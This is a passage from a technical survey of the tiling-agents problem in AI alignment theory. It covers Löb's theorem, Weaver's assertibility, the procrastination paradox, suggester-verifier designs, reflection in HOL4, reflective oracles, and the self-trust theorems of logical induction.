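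- *ZFC is consistent.* ZFC proves that every theory in Turing's sequence is consistent, so it proves everything that U(1) does. Any contradiction in U(1) would also be a contradiction in ZFC, so U(1) is consistent.
- *ZFC is inconsistent.* Then x exists, and U(1) amounts to PA plus "T(x − 1) is consistent", which is just T(x). X's own axiom states that T(x) is consistent.

Y can approve Z with the same argument, and each later successor can approve the next in the same way. If ZFC is consistent, the countdown has no starting number, so it never reaches zero. If ZFC is inconsistent, the chain still lasts for about x handovers.

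Fallenstein and Soares describe a 2013 result of Fallenstein's, an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only when they are statements that a finite calculation could refute if they were false. "Nobody ever opens an empty box" is such a statement, provided that a calculation can determine what is in the boxes.

Strictly speaking, Y's theory is weaker than X's, because U(0) proves that U(1) is consistent, while U(1) cannot prove its own consistency. The loss hardly matters in practice, since every theory in the sequence includes all of PA and proves that PA is consistent. Weaver notes that in both constructions, no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. But this chain also does not allow for a successor with stronger axioms.

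### Accepting a report and approving a deputy

In his own December 2013 treatment, Weaver distinguishes two kinds of trust. X might want to use Y's conclusions but make every decision itself, or X might want Y to act in its place. Weaver solves the first problem fairly cleanly but finds the second much harder.

Suppose Y reports that PA proves box 40 is full. X could adopt the rule that "PA proves A" is as good a reason to act as A itself. This covers Y's report, as well as any proof that X knows how to construct but that would be too long to write out. But X might instead prove "either the box is full, or PA proves that it is full". Either half would justify opening the box, but X may be unable to establish which half is true, and the rule does not cover the "or" statement itself.

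Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "is assertible", which means roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. The system keeps the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but not the converse. It also drops the classical law that every sentence is either true or false when the sentence mentions assertibility. With these restrictions, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system has no general way to infer A from "A is assertible".

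X then follows what Weaver calls the *box rule*, under which "A is assertible" is sufficient reason for an action whenever A is. When Y reports a proof that box 40 is full, X concludes that "box 40 is full" is assertible and opens the box without seeing the proof. X can handle the either-or case the same way.

Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. For example, if X starts from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", it can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would then let it open anything.

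So X can use the conclusions of a Y that is much faster and far better at finding proofs, as long as Y proves things in X's own system. The difficulty returns when Y acts for itself, because X then has to endorse in advance every judgement Y might make. Weaver's first suggestion is to let Y think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

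He also offers a solution for a Y that does act. X may take an action if it can prove that the action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible to degree κ₁, which means putting "it is assertible that" in front of the sentence κ₁ times. Y has to meet the same condition for κ₂, the next agent for κ₃, and so on, where

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

If Y's action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂, X can show that starting Y makes it assertible to degree κ₂ + 1, which is what X needs. A large enough κ₁ satisfies any finite part of the list, but no ordinary whole number satisfies all of it, because a whole number cannot go down by 1 forever. The system is still consistent, since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, but κ₁ behaves like a number larger than every ordinary whole number. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and thinks that any solution to the problem as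 posed probably has to be. His guarantee about false sentences covers any ordinary number of repetitions of "it is assertible that", but does not extend to κ₁ repetitions.

### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in a successor causes a failure of its own. Yudkowsky described it in 2013 as the *procrastination paradox*, and Fallenstein and Soares give a simple version. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button once, and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again at the next step with its code unchanged. It reasons as follows:

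1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, either I press it, or I have found a proof that the button will get pressed even if I wait again.
3. My proofs are reliable, so the button gets pressed either way.
4. It is therefore fine to wait.

The agent waits. At the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again, and it never presses the button.

Step 3 requires the trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it cannot justify waiting and has to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the obstacle as the reason the paradox does not arise in ZFC, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

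The paradox also limits what any repair can achieve. Suppose there were an endless, computable sequence of theories, each of which proved that *everything* the next one proves is true, and that successive programs in charge of the button used successive theories. Each program would prove that its successor will either press the button or have a reliable reason to wait, so each would wait. Every theory would then have proved "if I wait, somebody will press the button", which is false because nobody ever does. Sound theories can't prove false statements, so in a sequence of sound theories this trust can't cover every statement.

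Fallenstein's sequence has a sensible limit, because its theories do not prove each other sound for claims that no finite calculation could refute. "Somebody will press the button" is such a claim, since however many steps have passed, somebody might still press it at the next one. Under parametric polymorphism, X cannot prove that waiting works when κ = 0. It therefore has no general proof that waiting works, so it presses the button itself.

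These constructions suit goals that a definite event would violate, such as never opening an empty box. An open-ended task needs a deadline. If one of the programs must press the button by step 100, failure can be detected at that step, and the theories can again be used to justify trust in one another. Early programs may wait, but the last program before the deadline has no proof that waiting is allowed.

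Weaver's solution for successors that act is more vulnerable to endless postponement. It requires X to know that Y will act in some way, and starting another agent counts as acting. The conditions therefore seem to allow a chain in which each agent starts the next and none presses the button, even though every agent can prove that the goal is assertible to the required degree.

### A powerful proposer and a simple checker

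Fallenstein and Soares build their formal model around a design with three parts:

- a *fallback policy*, which is something safe to do by default, such as leaving every box shut
- a *suggester*, which may be very powerful and which nobody has to understand or trust
- a *verifier*, which checks proofs

Given the situation, the suggester proposes an action and a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback policy's. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy.

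Suppose the fallback is worth 0 and the suggester proposes opening box 40. The suggester might be a program that ran for a year on a thousand machines, but the verifier only has to check, line by line, a proof that opening the box is worth at least 0. As with the interactive proofs, checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A bad suggester can waste the agent's opportunities, but it can't make the agent do worse than the fallback in expectation, as long as the theory is sound and the definition of expected utility is correct. The second condition is hard to meet, and if the definition leaves out something that matters, the suggester may offer valid proofs for actions that damage it.

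The design applies to successors because rewriting oneself is also an action. X's suggester might propose replacing itself with a much better suggester that X cannot understand. To get this past the verifier, it has to prove three things:

- The action really does install the new program. (The model allows for some probability that the program then fails to run as designed.)
- The new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one.
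- Whatever proofs the new verifier accepts, their conclusions are true.

The first two are claims about the world and may be easy enough to prove. The third is the reflection principle, so the proof fails if both verifiers use ZFC, and X must then reject even a minor improvement.

Fallenstein and Soares get further by combining the design with Fallenstein's sequence, which requires claims that a finite calculation could refute. A comparison of total rewards over an unlimited future is not usually such a claim, but it becomes one if later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 unit at each step, and the steps are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The claim to be tested is that a new plan is at least as good as the fallback. If the fallback earns the full unit at the first step, its total is at least ½. If the new plan earns nothing in the first two steps, its total can never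 exceed ¼, so two steps are enough to refute the claim. With this kind of discounting and computable rewards, an agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites. They sketch this result but don't give the full proof.

In this version the suggester's speed, information and search methods can improve without limit, but the verifier's theory still can't get stronger. This may be the most practical of the repairs, because a designer could start with a short, well-tested verifier, keep it unchanged, and leave everything else open to change.

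The Gödel machine almost fits the design, since it too acts only on checked proofs. But its fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine, and a rewrite has to be strictly better than that. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, its later self could prove anything, and by luck it might "prove" that it should take the best possible action. They conclude that the machine cannot show that any rewrite beats leaving itself alone. This seems right for ordinary improvements, where the unchanged machine might do better later, but too strong as a general claim. In Schmidhuber's lever example, pressing the lever now earns the maximum and any delay loses reward, so no amount of luck could make waiting better.

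### Building reflection into a theorem prover

These results are all theoretical. Soares and Fallenstein left program verification out of their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), because many other researchers already worked on it. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar used that field's tools to see whether a reflection principle would work in real software. They chose HOL4, a program that checks every step of the proofs users write in higher-order logic (HOL). In *New paper* (2015), MIRI explains that few people had tried to model a verification system within itself, and that studying only the mathematics might mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties lie.

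The work uses two copies of the logic. The user proves things in *outer HOL*. *Inner HOL* is a description of the same logic in which formulas and proofs are data. The aim is a principle of the familiar form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ."

Fallenstein and Kumar use two steps to get from "inner HOL proves this formula" to "this formula is true". Earlier work had supplied the first step by showing, within HOL4, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms, where a model is a collection of sets that gives each symbol a meaning. For the second step, they construct a particular model in which each symbol means the same as it does outside inner HOL. If inner HOL proves "x + 1 > x", that formula is true in the model, and because the meanings match, x + 1 really is greater than x. A program produces the proof that the meanings match, starting with the smallest parts of a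 formula and working up to the whole.

By Gödel's theorem, this requires an extra assumption. The assumption used is that a certain very large infinite set exists, which is equivalent in content to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an assumption set theorists have long studied. Outer HOL includes the assumption and inner HOL does not, so outer HOL corresponds to the ZFC supervisor and inner HOL to the machine that used PA. Fallenstein and Kumar call the principle asymmetric because the inner logic cannot use the assumption to reflect again.

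To verify a system that repeatedly replaces itself, including the part that does the replacing, they extend the principle to *model polymorphism*, a technique from the report MIRI announced in 2015. The technique assumes an infinite hierarchy of large sets. The proof builds a model for each value of a number t, which plays much the same role as κ, so the user can apply reflection more than once.

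The work revealed a difficulty that the theory had not suggested. In HOL, a single symbol can apply to infinitely many types of object. "Length", for example, applies to lists of numbers, lists of truth values and lists of lists. The model has to give the symbol the right meaning for each type and keep the types distinct. Fallenstein and Kumar's program deals with this by handling only the finitely many types that occur in the formula at hand.

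The software does not support formulas that depend on axioms a user has added, because those axioms might be false. This is reasonable for a theorem prover, but it excludes successors that have found better axioms.

### Counting steps in the chocolate game

The chocolate game is a small example of how a program can accept its equals. X turned down its own copy because its rule was to accept only provable winners. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* tries two alternatives to that rule.

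One of them is to accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts its own copy under this rule, since "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivially provable. Unfortunately, X also accepts R, the program that refuses chocolate. Let S be the sentence "if X is a winner, then R is a winner".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then X accepts R, by its own rule.
2. A program that accepts R is not a winner, so X is not a winner.
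3. S is an "if" statement about X being a winner, so it is now true for the empty reason that X is not one.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. So X accepts R and loses.

The other rule counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, in three if it accepts a program that accepts one, and so on. X accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either.

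This rule works if PA is sound. X can't lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. So no Y that it accepts can lose in one step, and X can't lose in two. Then no Y that it accepts can lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on. X accepts its own copy, any Y that PA can prove behaves in the same way, and every program that PA can prove to be a winner. It rejects R, because PA can prove that R loses in one step and X doesn't.

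The rule avoids the Löbian obstacle because X only has to prove that Y is no closer to losing than X is, not that either program is a winner. As in parametric polymorphism, the argument moves one step at a time without specifying how many steps there are. The post leaves open whether the two methods are connected.

X can accept a Y that runs the same rule on a faster computer, but not one that uses ZFC in place of PA. ZFC can prove that X is a winner, because it can prove PA sound. If PA could prove that Y is no closer to losing than X, then ZFC could prove that Y is also a winner and so never accepts R. But Y accepts R if ZFC proves a certain false sentence, so ZFC would have proved that it cannot prove that sentence, and therefore that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. X therefore refuses this Y, although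 Y may well be a winner.

A comment on the post gives another rule, credited to Wei, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y accepts chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. This rule also lets X accept a copy of itself. It is stricter in one respect, because no successor can accept a program that X would reject. The post's author found a program that the step-counting rule allows but Wei's rule does not.

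The game is easy in important ways. X has an oracle for proofs, no player has to weigh one outcome against another, and a losing program loses after a finite number of steps. The game also has no button to press, so a chain that says yes to chocolate and otherwise keeps handing over to successors forever counts as a success.

### Logics that give up introspection

The repairs so far keep the laws that lead to Löb's theorem and change what X has to prove. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the laws. He works with the logics of knowledge and belief that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, in which a symbol such as B stands for "the agent believes that". These logics say nothing about proofs or programs, but Löb's theorem holds for belief whenever four conditions do:

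- The agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- If it believes "if A, then C" and believes A, it believes C.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A. This is *positive introspection*.

Most standard logics of belief include the last three, along with the law that the agent never believes a contradiction. That law is a theorem, so the agent believes it. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because it believes the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach says that such a logic *crashes*. He finds that S5 and S4, two well-known logics of knowledge, and KD45, the usual logic of belief, all crash once self-reference is allowed.

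His solution is to drop positive introspection. An agent in his logics may believe that a box is full without believing that it believes this. Something has to replace the connection between belief and knowledge that the older logics had, and he offers two candidates:

- *Reasonable Belief.* If the agent believes A, it doesn't also believe that it fails to know A.
- *Supported Belief.* If the agent believes A, it doesn't know that it fails to know A.

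Supported Belief is the weaker of the two, because the agent believes everything it knows. Both are much weaker than the principle that an agent believes all its beliefs amount to knowledge, which would restore positive introspection.

Ahrenbach shows that neither positive introspection nor Löb's theorem follows from his axioms. But the models he uses to show this contain no self-referential sentences, which cause a different problem. His logics keep the law that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. An example of a self-referential sentence is L, "the agent does not know L".

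1. If the agent knew L, then L would be true, so the agent would not know L. Therefore the agent does not know L.
2. That is exactly what L states, so L is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows L, which contradicts step 1.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this argument in 1960 as the paradox of the knower. It does not use positive introspection, so giving that up does not block it. Since Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent must be able to consider sentences like L, his logics of knowledge seem to be inconsistent for such agents. Weaver's system avoids a similar argument because it has no law that whatever is assertible is true.

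Ahrenbach's axioms for belief don't lead to this contradiction by themselves, so one could keep them and discard the axioms for knowledge. Löb's theorem would then not apply to X's beliefs. But only the law about knowledge allowed X to infer facts from an agent's state of mind. Without it, X cannot infer "the box is full" from "Y believes that the box is full", and X needs that inference before it can start Y.

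## Probabilistic trust in a later self that has thought longer (2013 to 2016)

X rarely needs to be certain about a box. If opening a full box gains 10 units and opening an empty one loses 4, opening a box has a positive expected gain whenever the chance that it is full is above 29 per cent. X could therefore do well by relying on a Y that is sometimes wrong, as long as the boxes that Y gives a 90 per cent chance of being full are full about nine times in ten. This is a weaker requirement than "whatever Y proves is true", and an agent can believe it about its own later self, up to a small margin, without contradiction.

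### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Löb's theorem restricts what X can prove about its own proofs. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked what happens if we replace "I can prove S" with "I am at least 90 per cent confident of S". He found that the theorem no longer holds under two assumptions. The first is that when X proves a sentence, it can also prove that its probability for that sentence exceeds any given number below 1. The second is that X can prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

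Let S be 0 = 1.

1. X can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that its probability for 0 ≠ 1 is above 0.95.
2. It can therefore prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.05.
3. The sentence "if I am at least 90 per cent confident that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" has an "if" part that X can prove false, so X can prove the whole sentence.
4. If Löb's theorem held for confidence, X would also have to prove 0 = 1. But X has already proved the opposite.

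Only the second step has no counterpart for proof. A theory that has proved "not S" cannot rule out that it also proves S, because that would amount to proving itself consistent. But the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, so a high probability for one means a low probability for the other.

Armstrong also identified where the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails. The proof requires that whenever a theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. The version for probabilities needs a margin. If X's confidence in a sentence is above 90 per cent, X can be almost certain that it is above 89.9 per cent, or 89.99, but not that it is above 90. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but Löb's proof works only if it is zero. Ahrenbach avoided the theorem by dropping positive introspection altogether, whereas here X gives up only exactness about its own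 confidence.

### Knowing one's own probabilities, but not exactly

Armstrong's argument would matter little if no consistent set of probabilities met his assumptions. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had proposed a candidate in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Tarski had shown that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The draft asks for something slightly weaker, a language with a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner gives to the sentences of that same language, including sentences about P. The reasoner should satisfy this scheme for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

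if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if X's probability that a box is full lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, X is certain that it does.

The strict inequalities matter for sentences that refer to themselves. Let W be the sentence "P(W) is less than 0.3". If P(W) were below 0.3, X would be certain of this and so would give W a probability of 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, X would be certain that W was false and so would give it a probability of 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) must be exactly 0.3.

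X can then be certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or between any other limits on either side of 0.3. But it can't be certain that P(W) is exactly 0.3, because it would then know that W is false. Instead, it assigns probability 0.3 to P(W) being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to P(W) not being below 0.3.

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists, but the proof does not show how to compute it. The scheme also describes a single, finished set of beliefs. It lets X know what it thinks now, but it does not model a later self that has thought for longer.

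### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Self-reference also caused X's program for predicting Y to fail. If Y ran the program and did the opposite of what it predicted, the prediction was always wrong. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that avoids this problem by answering some questions at random.

Anyone can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and that program may consult the oracle too. For a program that is sure to finish, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p, no if it is below p, and either one, possibly chosen at random, if it is exactly p.

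Suppose Y asks the oracle whether Y will open the next box with probability above ½, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, Y would never open the box, and if it always answered no, Y would always open it, so both fixed answers would be wrong. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time. Y then opens the box with probability exactly ½, and in that case the rules allow any answer.

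Fallenstein and others proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, but their proof did not construct one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gave a construction. A program starts with a rough oracle that covers only the first few questions. It tests this oracle by running the relevant programs for a limited number of steps, then tries to extend it to more questions with finer probabilities, and backtracks whenever no extension passes the test. Each answer eventually settles near the right value, but nobody can tell when this has happened.

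### Agents of equal power

The construction solved a problem in game theory. An agent that learns by updating probabilities can come to predict another agent only if its initial beliefs give that agent's actual strategy some probability, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This is hard to arrange when both agents are learning, because each agent's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other's.

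Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get ¾ if they cooperate and ¼ if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and to defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if they also consider it possible that the other player copies their last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider. An agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment to predict it, and two agents that are part of each other's environment cannot both be the more powerful one.

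The solution is for an ideal learner to consider everything that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. The learner can itself be computed with the oracle, so it is one of the possibilities it considers. The environment may then contain other agents "of equal power", as Leike and colleagues put it, and each of them still has a grain of truth.

This does not ensure that the agents act well. In an unknown environment, an agent that maximises expected utility may never learn that an action is safe, because it initially thinks the action is dangerous and so never tries it. Leike and colleagues therefore also study agents that use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. These agents explore enough to learn, and eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, in which no agent could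 gain much by changing its strategy alone.

Two papers from 2025 extend this work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* covers a wider range of games and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent, did not treat itself as part of its environment. The paper shows that reflective oracles, and a variant it calls reflective universal inductors, can supply the grain of truth for agents that treat themselves this way.

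Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks this approach cannot explain trust in a stronger successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, an invitation to work with him on tiling, he describes reflective oracles as a kind of "prophecy", because a program can use them to look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. This foresight makes trust easy, but a bounded agent does not have it.

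This objection seems right. An X with a reflective oracle could ask whether Y is likely to open box 40. It could also ask about a program that computes the millionth digit of π, so it would not need a faster Y. Reflective oracles let agents model their equals without an infinite regress, but they do so by removing the limits that make successors hard to trust.

### A market in mathematical sentences

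*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps those limits. It describes a reasoner that can run as a program and must form beliefs about computations it has not finished.

They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices. A price of 50 cents for "the millionth digit of π is even" corresponds to a probability of ½. A separate program slowly lists the theorems of some trusted theory, such as PA.

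A *trader* is a strategy for placing orders each day based on the prices so far. A small change in prices must cause only a small change in the orders. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Here "possible" means consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems listed so far. The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader exploits the market if a program can compute the trader's orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner that meets this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

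This criterion relaxes the ban on Dutch books. A better-informed trader can still win a single bet against a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can keep winning such bets without limit. Suppose the reasoner always priced "the nth digit of π is even" at 70 cents until it had computed the digit, although only half the digits are even. A trader who kept selling shares at that price would make about 20 cents a share on average, and could do so forever at limited risk. The price must therefore approach 50 cents, unless the digits can be predicted efficiently.

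Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. The main step is to find prices at which a given trader has nothing to gain. Their argument uses a rule that raises the price of every share the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. A program can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, or $1 in total over all time. The full algorithm applies this step to a single trader that combines all the efficient ones, after giving each of them a budget.

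### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

A logical inductor can become confident in a theorem before seeing a proof. Suppose an efficient program lists theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. The inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof won't appear for another thousand years. If the prices stayed low, a trader could repeatedly buy shares, wait for the proofs and collect a dollar for each share.

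A similar result concerns stronger theories. The supervisor who relied on proofs in PA could not certify a machine that acted on ZFC proofs, but a logical inductor based on PA can gain some confidence in ZFC. Any computable function, however fast it grows, can set a maximum proof length for each day. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor becomes almost certain over time that no proof of a contradiction in ZFC is shorter than that day's maximum.

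The supervisor could apply this to the boxes filled according to the digits of π. If ZFC proved that an odd digit was even, combining that proof with a calculation of the digit would give a contradiction, whose length she could bound in advance. She could therefore become almost certain that the machine would open no empty box before a given deadline.

Her probability that ZFC has no contradiction of any proof length would settle strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that claim. Her confidence rests on experience of how searches for contradictions turn out rather than on insight into the axioms of set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this result alone is not impressive, since a program could get it by assuming every theory to be consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that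 an efficient program can list, often long before anyone could find the contradictions.

### Expecting no net change

The most important results here concern what a logical inductor believes about its own later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues pick out a later self with a *deferral function* f, which gives a later day f(n) for every day n, such as n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ. The only other condition is that a program can compute f(n) in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of f(n), so working out the day takes little time compared with waiting for it.

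Let φₙ be the nth sentence in a sequence that an efficient program can write out. We write m for f(n), Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n, and Eₙ for the average value it expects some quantity to have, according to its beliefs on day n. The first theorem is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)],

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks towards zero as n grows. In other words, the inductor's probability today is about equal to the average of the probabilities it might have later. It doesn't think "this box is probably empty, but tomorrow I expect to think that it is probably full". If it expected that, it would already have changed its mind.

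For ordinary observations, this principle follows from the laws of probability. If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, she should be convinced today. The theorem extends the principle to an agent that is not logically omniscient and whose beliefs change because it has calculated more.

This is still not trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, adapted here to a box. X thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. It is sure that its later self will have time to work out which, but will react insanely to the answer by becoming certain of the opposite.

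The average later probability is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, the same as X's probability now, yet X should do the opposite of whatever its later self advises. The first theorem rules out a later self that X expects to be too optimistic or too pessimistic on average, but not one that is confident in the wrong answer.

### The self-trust theorem

What X wants is a guarantee that its later self will be confident for good reasons. Roughly, for any probability p,

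Pₙ(φₙ, given that Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows". If X learned only that its later self would give the sentence a probability above p, X would give it a probability of at least about p now. The insane later self clearly fails this test. Given that the later self will be certain the box is full, X's probability that it is full is 0.

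The exact theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a gradual test of whether the later probability is above pₙ. It is 0 if the later probability is pₙ or less, rises steadily to 1 over a short distance δₙ, and stays at 1 after that. Dividing both sides by the average value of Ind gives the rough version above, except that the gradual test replaces a sharp cut-off. (The theorem uses the undivided form because the average value of Ind might be zero.)

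The reasoning behind the theorem is fairly short, apart from the error terms.

1. X's expectation of a quantity today is about equal to what it expects to expect on day m. This applies to the whole quantity on the left, 1(φₙ) · Ind.
2. On day m, X will know its own probability for φₙ, so it will know the value of Ind. Its expectation of 1(φₙ) · Ind on that day will therefore be about Pₘ(φₙ) · Ind.
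3. Wherever Ind is above 0, Pₘ(φₙ) is above pₙ. So Pₘ(φₙ) · Ind is always at least pₙ · Ind, and the same holds for the averages that X expects today.

As an example, suppose X thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a box is full. Its contents depend on a long calculation that X has not carried out. X expects that, after working on it until day m, it will have one of two probabilities:

| Later probability that the box is full | Chance of this, as X sees it now | Contribution to the average |
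|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 |

The contributions add up to 0.15, so X expects no net change. If someone tells X that its later probability will be above 0.95, then by the self-trust theorem X should think the box is at least 95 per cent likely to be full, apart from the shrinking error. X does not need to know how the calculation will come out or what its later self will notice.

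Skyrms had to assume something close to this to extend Good's theorem. For a logical inductor, it follows in the long run from not being exploitable.

### A sentence about its own future probability

The rough version of the theorem is false for some sentences, and an agent that satisfied it for every sentence would be making a mistake. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day m, the probability of this sentence will be below 0.5".

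If X learns that its later probability for φₙ will be 0.5 or more, it can conclude that φₙ is false and should give it a probability of 0. The later self cannot use its own exact probability to correct that same probability, but X can use it to set its current one. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, an agent with precise access to its later beliefs could outperform them on sentences of this kind.

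The gradual test removes the conflict. On day m, the probability of φₙ will be very close to 0.5. Traders would buy if it were clearly lower, because the sentence would then be true, and sell if it were clearly higher, because the sentence would then be false. No efficient trader can tell which side of 0.5 the price will fall on.

Two values of p show how the theorem copes with this.

- *p = 0.49.* The later probability is almost certain to pass this test, so learning that it does tells X almost nothing. X goes on giving the sentence a probability of about 0.5, which is above 0.49.
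- *p = 0.5.* The sentence is false whenever the later probability passes this test, so the left side of the formula is about 0. But the later probability is never far enough above 0.5 to give the gradual test much weight, so the right side is about 0 too.

The theorem therefore holds in both cases, and X can still recognize the paradox. If we tell X that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, it will assign the sentence a very low probability, but if we tell it only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it will assign about 0.5.

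The 2013 scheme used the same device. The logical inductor adds a computable method and a later self that has done more work.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Here, a smaller reasoner defers to a larger one. With f(n) = 2ⁿ, the self on day 20 considers the self on day 1,048,576. It cannot run the later self's calculations or foresee their results, but it can still expect a claim to be likely true if the later self is highly confident in it. No proof-based method in this subject gives X this kind of trust in conclusions that its later self will reach by induction. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem likely to be strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious.

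The day 20 example is only an illustration, because the theorem gives no guarantee about that day. The error eventually shrinks to zero, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on how quickly this happens as poor. A market remains a logical inductor even if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore publish nonsense for its first million days, including about its later self, and still satisfy the criterion. The theorem also concerns infinite sequences of sentences that an efficient program can generate, so X may be wrong about any one box, however accurate it is in the long run.

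The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also can't choose which calculations to run, so it can't postpone a pointless one to work on an urgent one.

The later self is the same process run for longer. In terms of the four senses of "stronger", it has done more computation, and it may have received more information if the program that lists theorems also reports observations. The theorem holds because a trader who buys a share from X today can sell it back to X's later self, and the threat of such trades keeps the two sets of prices in line. It does not cover a Y built to a different design, because nothing similar ties X's prices to those of an unrelated program, even one that is better at predicting the contents of boxes.

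More seriously, the theorem covers only beliefs. X might be right to accept its later self's 96 per cent confidence that a box is full, but whether the later self will open the box also depends on its goals and decision rule. Later work addresses both beliefs and decisions. A condition called total trust extends deference from single sentences to every quantity, and Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical inductors to make decisions.

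### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

A logical inductor learns which methods to trust from their track record, which is a slow way to recognise a good argument. For example, mathematicians are confident that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). Nobody has proved this, but there is a simple argument for it. Roughly one number in ten near 10,000 is prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one number in a hundred would start a pair. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but slowly enough that the expected number of pairs still grows without limit.

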